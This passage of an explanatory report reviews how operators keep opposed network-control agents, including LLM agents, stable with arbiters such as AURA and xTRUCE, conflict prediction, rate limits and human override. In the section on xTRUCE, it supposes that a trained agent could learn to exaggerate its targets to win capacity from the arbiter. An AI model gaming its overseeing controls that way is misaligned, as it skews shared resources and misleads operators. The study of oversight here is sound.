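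Targets make failures less dangerous but can also make them harder to notice. If the ramp model chose the standard mode every time, the expressway would run exactly as it did under the conventional controller, and the operator might not realise that the LLM was contributing nothing.

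## How can agents with opposed goals be kept stable in operation?

An operator that buys agents from several suppliers usually can't retrain them together, so it has to keep them stable from outside, by acting on the changes they propose. Mobile networks offer the most evidence on how to do this, because their automatic controls have conflicted with each other since 4G. *Conflict Management in Autonomous Radio Access Networks* (Wadud, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) reviews 106 papers on the problem. In a typical case, a load-balancing program lowers a handover setting so that phones leave a crowded cell sooner. A second program, which prevents dropped connections, detects phones switching too early and raises the same setting, so the two keep overwriting each other's values.

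In 4G networks, a single supplier usually wrote all these programs and could design them to avoid such clashes, for example by keeping load balancing within limits that are safe for handovers. Under Open RAN, the suppliers may be competitors who don't reveal how their agents work. Operators can instead use an arbiter, a component that admits or rejects agents' proposed actions before they reach the shared system.

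### Two agents and one cap

In *Taming the Agentic RAN*, Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026) tested an arbiter called AURA on a small 5G network. They ran real base-station software but simulated the radio link and the two phones. The base station had 51 resource blocks, the units of radio capacity it allocates. One phone's service needed delays of at most 18 milliseconds, and the other's needed at least 8 megabits per second (Mbit/s).

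Each service has a quota, the most blocks it may use at once. A cap limits the blocks available to both services together. If the quotas add up to more than the cap, the base station shrinks them in proportion. Two agents adjust these numbers every five seconds:

- The delay agent adds 2 blocks to the first service's quota if its delay is above 18 ms. It can also enlarge the second service's quota if throughput is too low, and it lowers the quotas again when both services are comfortably within their targets.
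- The energy agent lowers the cap by 2 blocks if the services use less than 72% of it, and raises it by 2 if they use more than 92%.

Hashemi Natanzi and Tang describe a loop between a delay agent and an energy agent, neither of which has information about the other. The delay agent enlarges its quota to gain headroom. The energy agent treats the spare capacity as waste and lowers the cap, which lengthens the delay, so the delay agent enlarges its quota again.

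Hashemi Natanzi and Tang gave both agents fixed rules so that any instability would come from the agents' interaction and not from training. The study therefore doesn't test learned agents, which might behave less predictably or adapt to the arbiter.

### Three checks before an action

AURA needs no information about how an agent decides. Each proposal declares its effect on the shared settings, and the arbiter admits it only if it passes three checks:

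1. **Feasible result.** The quotas must fit under the cap, the cap must not exceed 51 blocks, and the delay service's quota must stay above a floor.
2. **Minimum wait.** At least 8 seconds must have passed since the last change to the same setting. Engineers call this a dwell time.
3. **Minimum change.** The change must be at least 1 block, which keeps out adjustments too small to matter. Engineers call this a deadband.

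If two proposals conflict, one that restores a service guarantee takes precedence over one that saves energy. The agent whose proposal is rejected receives the reason.

The wait must be longer than the loop delay, the time between a decision and the first measurements that reflect it. Here the loop delay consists of the five seconds between decisions, about one second for measurement and about a quarter of a second to apply the change. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang put the total at about seven seconds.

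Suppose the delay agent adds 2 blocks at second 0. At second 5 its measurements still predate the change, so it requests 2 more, although the first 2 may have been enough. A 4-second wait would let this request through, but an 8-second wait would block it. The agent's next turn is at second 10, when its measurements include the first change.

However, the wait applies to each setting separately, so the energy agent can still lower the cap just after the delay agent has enlarged its quota, before either has seen the effect. In that case, only the feasibility check limits the harm.

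Hashemi Natanzi and Tang sketch a proof that, under these rules, the admitted changes stop after finitely many steps and every state along the way is feasible. The proof doesn't establish that the final state is good.

### What arbitration changed

Hashemi Natanzi and Tang made five six-minute runs in each of four conditions. Each run included two periods of heavier traffic for the delay-sensitive service. The table gives the averages. Swings are measured in blocks and exclude the first 40 seconds, and percentages are shares of measurement windows.

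| Condition | Swing of delay service's quota | Swing of cap | Delay above 18 ms | Throughput below 8 Mbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed settings, no agents | 0 | 0 | 82.8% | 0.6% |
| Delay agent alone | 19.0 | 0 | 81.7% | 55.0% |
| Both agents, no arbiter | 10.4 | 8.4 | 84.5% | 40.2% |
| Both agents with AURA | 1.4 | 0.4 | 92.9% | 0.3% |

Compared with letting both agents run freely, arbitration cut the cap's movement from 8.4 blocks to 0.4, and the second service almost always got the throughput it needed.

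But the fixed settings in the first row did about as well on throughput and better on delay. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang also fixed the settings where the arbitrated agents had settled, with quotas of 26 and 18 blocks under a cap of 44. The delay was then too long in 87.0% of windows, about 6 percentage points fewer than with the agents running. With only five runs per condition, chance could explain part of that gap, but these figures give no evidence that the agents served the phones better than no agents. The agents' only improvement was lowering the cap from 48 blocks to 44, a proxy for an energy saving that the study did not measure.

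The delay was too long more than 80% of the time in every condition, because the simulated radio adds a noisy delay of its own. Extra blocks did little to reduce the delay, so the delay agent kept requesting more. The experiment is therefore a fair test of whether an arbiter can restrain such an agent, but it is poorly suited to testing whether arbitrated agents can reach their goals.

### Did the agents really drive each other?

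In the throughput results, the worst harm to a service occurred with only one agent running. The delay agent alone starved the second service in 55% of windows, and adding the energy agent reduced this to 40%. These results point against the paper's central claim that the two agents together cause trouble that neither causes alone.

It isn't clear that the quotas caused the starvation, either. Even if the delay service's quota grew to the 48-block cap, proportional shrinking would leave the other service about 13 of its 18 blocks. In a calibration test, 13 blocks carried 17 Mbit/s, twice what the service needed. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang report that the simulated radio can starve one phone when it lacks computing power, but they rule this out here because the processors were only about 10% busy. But that figure is an average over eight processor cores, so one thread running at 70% would add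 only 9 points to it.

The claim about the cap has a gap too. The cap didn't move when the delay agent ran alone, but the delay agent can't change the cap. The informative test would have been to run the energy agent alone, which the study never did. At the rate in the calibration test, the normal traffic of 30 Mbit/s needs about 23 blocks, or 48% of the initial cap. The energy agent cuts the cap whenever use is below 72%, so this rough calculation suggests it would have kept cutting until the cap was about 32 blocks, even without the delay agent.

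One link in the supposed loop also looks weak. The energy agent measures use as blocks used divided by the cap. A larger quota that the delay service doesn't fill changes neither number directly, though it could lower measured use indirectly, for example by displacing the other service's traffic.

Finally, Hashemi Natanzi and Tang predict that the cap should swing by at least 4 blocks, because an agent that acts every 5 seconds on information about 7 seconds old takes at least two steps of 2 blocks before it sees the effect of the first. In the second period of heavy traffic and the minute after it, the cap swung by 0, 2, 0, 2 and 6 blocks in the five runs, so only one run reached the predicted minimum. They count the swings of 2 as recurrences, but a single adjustment would also produce a swing of 2.

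The experiment gives much stronger evidence that an arbiter can stabilize two agents than that these two agents were making each other oscillate. The general concern is still reasonable, because delayed feedback between opposed controllers is a well-known cause of oscillation in control engineering, and simultaneous updates can similarly make learning agents circle an equilibrium.

### Looking for the best compromise

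AURA can only accept or reject a proposal. *xTRUCE* (Xia, Hu and colleagues, 2026) presents an arbiter for the faster xApps that chooses the action itself. Agents submit only targets, such as a data rate or a power limit, and the arbiter looks for the settings that come closest to meeting them.

It can relax the agents' targets, but not physical limits, such as a transmitter's maximum power, or the operator's rules. Those rules include guaranteed data rates for protected users and limits on how far power and capacity shares may change in one step.

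The operator sorts the most important targets into priority classes. The arbiter first makes the shortfall in the top class as small as possible. It then holds that result fixed and does the same for each lower class in turn. Unlike a weighted sum, this method never accepts a high-priority loss in exchange for a low-priority gain, however large the gain. Within a class, the arbiter minimizes the sum of the squared shortfalls, which spreads an unavoidable loss across the targets. If two equally important targets must fall short by 6 units in total, the sum is 36 when the whole loss falls on one target and 9 + 9 = 18 when it is split evenly.

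Squaring also lets an agent gain by exaggerating its target. Suppose two agents in the same class share 10 units of capacity and each asks for 8. Each gets 5. If the first asks for 12 instead, minimizing the sum of squared shortfalls gives it 7 and the other 3. The operator sets the priorities and weights, but the agents supply the targets. Wadud and colleagues found no study of radio networks that used a method in which an agent does best by reporting honestly. A trained agent could learn to exaggerate by trial and error, even if nobody designed it to cheat.

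Xia and colleagues tested the arbiter in a simulated network of four cells and 20 users with four scripted agents, whose proposals they corrupted to imitate an LLM's errors. The arbiter never broke a physical limit or let a protected user fall below the guaranteed rate. A simpler scheme that only trimmed actions to the physical limits left at least one protected user below that rate in 65% to 92% of steps. The comparison is rather uneven, because the simpler scheme ignored the guaranteed rates, which xTRUCE requires every action to meet. Xia and colleagues also used only simulated networks in which the guaranteed rates were achievable. If a storm or a broken transmitter made them impossible, xTRUCE would have no permitted action to choose.

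The priority order made little difference to the most important users because the guaranteed rate of 2 Mbit/s already protected them. Under the heaviest load, an otherwise identical arbiter without priorities missed the top target of 3 Mbit/s by about 0.1 Mbit/s. Adding priorities kept that shortfall near zero but increased the second class's shortfall by up to 0.7 Mbit/s.

After each decision, the arbiter sends every agent a "conflict certificate" that lists the agent's shortfall and the limits that caused it. Xia and colleagues tried this with two LLMs over 16 rounds. ChatGPT-5.6 Terra, in charge of service quality, started with an impossible target of 20 Mbit/s. Claude Sonnet 5, in charge of energy, started with a limit of 50 watts per cell, which is what an active cell consumes before it transmits. The table shows the share of rounds in which the target remained unmet.

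| Feedback to the agent | ChatGPT-5.6, data rate | Claude Sonnet 5, power |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict certificate | 24% | 29% |
| Only whether the target was met | 79% | 82% |
| None | 99% | 96% |

The certificates resolved the conflict by giving the agents enough information to request achievable targets. The agents lowered their targets, which was right here because the original ones could not be met.

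### Predicting a conflict before deployment

An operator could avoid some conflicts by not installing incompatible agents together. *Predicting Conflict Impact on Performance in O-RAN* describes a way to estimate the effect of a conflict without running the agents at the same time. Each agent runs alone on a test network, which records how often each setting and each level of performance occurs. The method then averages the records, giving more weight to agents that act more often. If one agent acts every 2 seconds and the other every 10, their weights are 5/6 and 1/6.

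In the experiment, an energy-saving agent and a throughput agent both controlled the same setting, the number of resource blocks. The table compares the predicted and measured distributions for three timing combinations. It shows the average gap between the two cumulative distributions, which ranges from 0 (identical) to 1 (completely different).

| Quantity | Gap between the two agents run alone | Gap between prediction and measurement |
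|---|---|---|
| Resource blocks | 0.59 | 0.06–0.12 |
| Throughput | 0.23 | 0.01–0.03 |
| Data waiting to be sent | 0.16 | 0.01–0.03 |

The predictions were good on this measure. The first column also shows that agents can disagree widely over a setting without much harm to the service. The agents favored very different numbers of blocks, but throughput differed far less because traffic was light.

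The method assumes that each agent behaves the same alongside other agents as it does alone. The prediction was worst when the energy agent acted five times as often as the other agent. Alone, the energy agent gradually works down to very few blocks, but the other agent kept interrupting this reduction. According to the paper, accuracy may fall when agents strongly affect each other's decisions, which is when an operator most needs a prediction.

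A distribution also leaves out the order of events. A network that switches between 10 and 40 blocks every second has the same distribution as one that spends an hour at 10 and the next hour at 40. The first may be unusable and the second stable. So an operator who worries about oscillation still has to run the agents together, ideally in a test network.

### Letting compatible agents share a control

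Arbitration prevents agents from acting even when their actions would do no harm. Zolghadr and Santos's compatibility test, mentioned earlier, could avoid some of these restrictions by showing when no arbiter is needed. In one of their simulations, a throughput agent's goal was met anywhere between 37 and 59 Mbit/s, and an energy agent's anywhere between 30 and 52. Both goals are met between 37 and 52, and neither agent acts while throughput stays in that range, so no arbiter is needed. With more agents, testing each pair is enough, because if every pair's ranges overlap on every measure they share, some range suits all the agents.

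When the network had enough traffic to reach the shared range, throughput missed the agents' ranges by about 0.2% on average, compared with about 4% under an arbiter that always favoured the energy agent. Zolghadr and colleagues therefore propose arbitrating only between agents that fail the test.

Overlapping ranges don't help if the network can't reach the values they share. With 30 phones that each needed 1 Mbit/s, throughput couldn't reach 37 Mbit/s under any policy. In another test, the shared range was so narrow that none of the six available block allocations produced a throughput inside it, and the average miss rose to about 5.8%. AURA's delay agent had a similar problem, because no setting in that experiment reliably kept the delay below 18 ms.

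All of this evidence comes from simulations of two agents that stop acting once they reach their targets. To use the method with an agent trained to maximise throughput, an engineer would first have to give it a target, for instance by giving no extra reward for throughput above 50 Mbit/s.

### Rate limits and human override

The arbiters above are research prototypes. A large outage in October 2025 at AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, provides a documented example of simpler safeguards in use. Like network agents, the programs involved acted independently on shared systems with out-of-date information, though they were ordinary automation rather than AI agents and their goals weren't opposed.

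According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, three copies of one program kept a database's internet addresses up to date. Each copy checked that its plan was newer than the current one, but only once, before it began. One copy ran so slowly that another installed a newer plan before it finished. The slow copy then overwrote the new plan with its old one. A clean-up routine deleted the old plan as obsolete, which removed all the addresses. The automation couldn't repair the damage, so engineers fixed it by hand.

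An arbiter could fail in the same way if the system changes after it approves an action but before the action takes effect. Its feasibility check has to account for the system's state when the action takes effect, not just when the arbiter approves it.

Hours later, another part of AWS began to oscillate. Automatic health checks tested new servers before their network settings had arrived, so healthy equipment alternately failed and passed. The automation kept removing it from service and bringing it back. This extra work slowed the health checks, so the system took even more capacity out of service. Monitoring detected the problem at 6:52 a.m. At 9:36 a.m., engineers switched off the automatic removal, and the connection errors stopped. They switched it back on at 2:09 p.m., once the underlying fault was gone.

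Human override worked, but it took effect nearly three hours after detection. An xApp can make thousands of decisions in that time. An override is useful against persistent problems, provided the system can run without the agent the engineers switch off.

AWS afterwards announced a "velocity control", a limit on how much capacity one load balancer may remove when health checks fail. The limit works without anyone having to diagnose the cause. Suppose false alarms affect 60% of the servers and the automation may remove only 20%. The other 80% keep working while people investigate. If the alarms are genuine, though, two thirds of the broken servers stay in use. The right limit depends on whether it is worse to remove healthy servers or to keep broken ones.

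*Agentic AI-RAN* (He, Luo and colleagues, 2026) proposes similar limits for AI agents in networks. Before every action, a gate checks the predicted risk, the uncertainty, the number of cells affected and the number of recent changes, among other things. If an action fails, the system makes the step smaller, waits, or returns to an approved earlier configuration.

Their waiting rule is more flexible than AURA's. It blocks only the reversal of a recent change and makes an exception for emergencies. AURA blocks any further change to the setting for 8 seconds, even if the first change turns out to be a serious mistake.

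In simulations of 12 cells, removing the gate increased energy use, control messages and the number of actions more than removing any other component. Large actions had side effects that later actions had to correct. He et al. report these results only on a relative scale from best to worst, so the size of the benefit is unclear. They also removed all of the gate's checks at once, so the experiment can't show whether the waiting rule mattered more than the others.

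### Trial runs and fallback controllers

Before giving an agent control, an operator can let it make proposals that nobody carries out, which engineers often call shadow mode. Published trials of this kind with competing network agents are hard to find. The closest case Wadud and colleagues describe is a 4G network tool that predicted the effects of different configurations and presented the best options to the operator, who made the decision.

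In the AURA experiment, the delay was above the target in 83% of windows with fixed settings. In a trial run, the delay agent would have repeatedly requested more capacity, and an engineer might have noticed that the target was unrealistic before the agent took any blocks from the other service.

But shadow mode can't reveal a feedback loop between two agents, because their proposals aren't carried out and neither agent has to respond to the other. A sensible next stage is to give both agents real control over a single cell at a quiet hour, with small steps and a person watching, and to extend their authority only if the settings stay stable. A simulated copy of the network, or digital twin, can reveal some of these loops if it is accurate enough. Wadud and colleagues describe an arbiter that tracks the errors in its twin's predictions and returns to the best action already tested when the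 errors grow too large.

Even a well-tested arbiter may not answer in time, and an LLM may not answer at all. A fallback controller then takes over. xTRUCE has several fallbacks in a fixed order:

1. Use the newly calculated action if it is ready and has passed its checks.
2. Otherwise, use a standby action if the arbiter has recently prepared one.
3. Otherwise, repeat the previous action, but only if it still satisfies all the limits.
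4. Otherwise, use a simple baseline that meets the limits with as little transmission power as possible.

The check in the third step matters because an action that was safe a second ago may now be unsafe. For example, if a protected user has moved behind a building, the old power level may no longer deliver the guaranteed rate.

Xia and colleagues also tested the system over the air, with one indoor cell, four devices and scripted agents. The arbiter had a tenth of a second for each decision. It missed that deadline in 58 of 540 steps, and in another 33 it finished without an approved new action. The fallbacks handled these steps, about 17% of the total, and none of them broke a limit.

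He et al. use an LLM only for decisions that can take minutes. If the LLM fails to respond, the faster controllers keep following the last approved plan. If it proposes a budget that breaks a limit, the system substitutes a cautious default and records the rejection for the operator.

### Does the arbiter make the whole system too cautious?

An arbiter that rejects nearly everything the agents propose could make the system as passive as overly cautious agents would, even if its agents are as active as ever.

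AURA came close to this. The network started with quotas of 22 and 18 blocks under a cap of 48, which left 8 blocks unassigned. Two admitted steps by each agent were enough to raise the first quota to 26 and lower the cap to 44, so the quotas filled the cap exactly. Any further quota increase or cap cut then failed the feasibility check. Over five runs, the two agents had about 720 turns in total, and the arbiter rejected 548 proposals, 537 for failing the feasibility check and 11 for failing the minimum wait.

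Hashemi Natanzi and Tang attribute the rejections mainly to the energy agent's attempts to lower the cap. But they counted rejections by check, not by agent. Since the delay was above its target 93% of the time, the delay agent must also have been requesting more blocks at almost every turn.

One suggested fix is to let an agent change several settings in a single proposal. At the resting point, the delay agent can't raise its quota to 28 because the cap is 44. A joint proposal for a quota of 28 and a cap of 46 would pass. This would end the deadlock but leave the energy agent worse off, and it would help the delay service only if more blocks shortened the delay.

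Freezing the settings can be acceptable, and it did little harm in this experiment because fixed settings did well. But an arbiter that keeps the current settings is only as good as those settings. If traffic had doubled after the agents deadlocked, the delay agent couldn't have enlarged a quota until the energy agent raised the cap, which it does only when the services use more than 92% of it.

xTRUCE is less likely to get stuck in this way because it searches for the best permitted action instead of judging one proposal at a time. It can still become more passive as the network grows. In simulations with 5 users, it always used a newly calculated action. With 30 users, it did so in only 71% of steps, because the calculation often took too long. In the rest, it used a standby, an old action or the low-power baseline.

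Agents that learn alongside an arbiter could make the problem worse. If the arbiter rejects every attempt an agent makes in some situation, the attempts all score the same and GRPO has nothing to learn from. If engineers add a penalty for rejected proposals, the safest policy is to propose nothing, so the agent becomes cautious as well. Training with a safety filter has helped drones learn to work within its limits, but neither AURA nor xTRUCE has been tested this way, because none of their agents learned during the experiments.

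Stability is therefore weak evidence that the system is working well. Wadud and colleagues found that few studies check afterwards whether a decision resolved the conflict. An operator can count how many proposals the arbiter accepts and compare each agent's results with what fixed settings achieve. If the fixed settings perform as well, the operator can switch off the agents and do without the arbiter.
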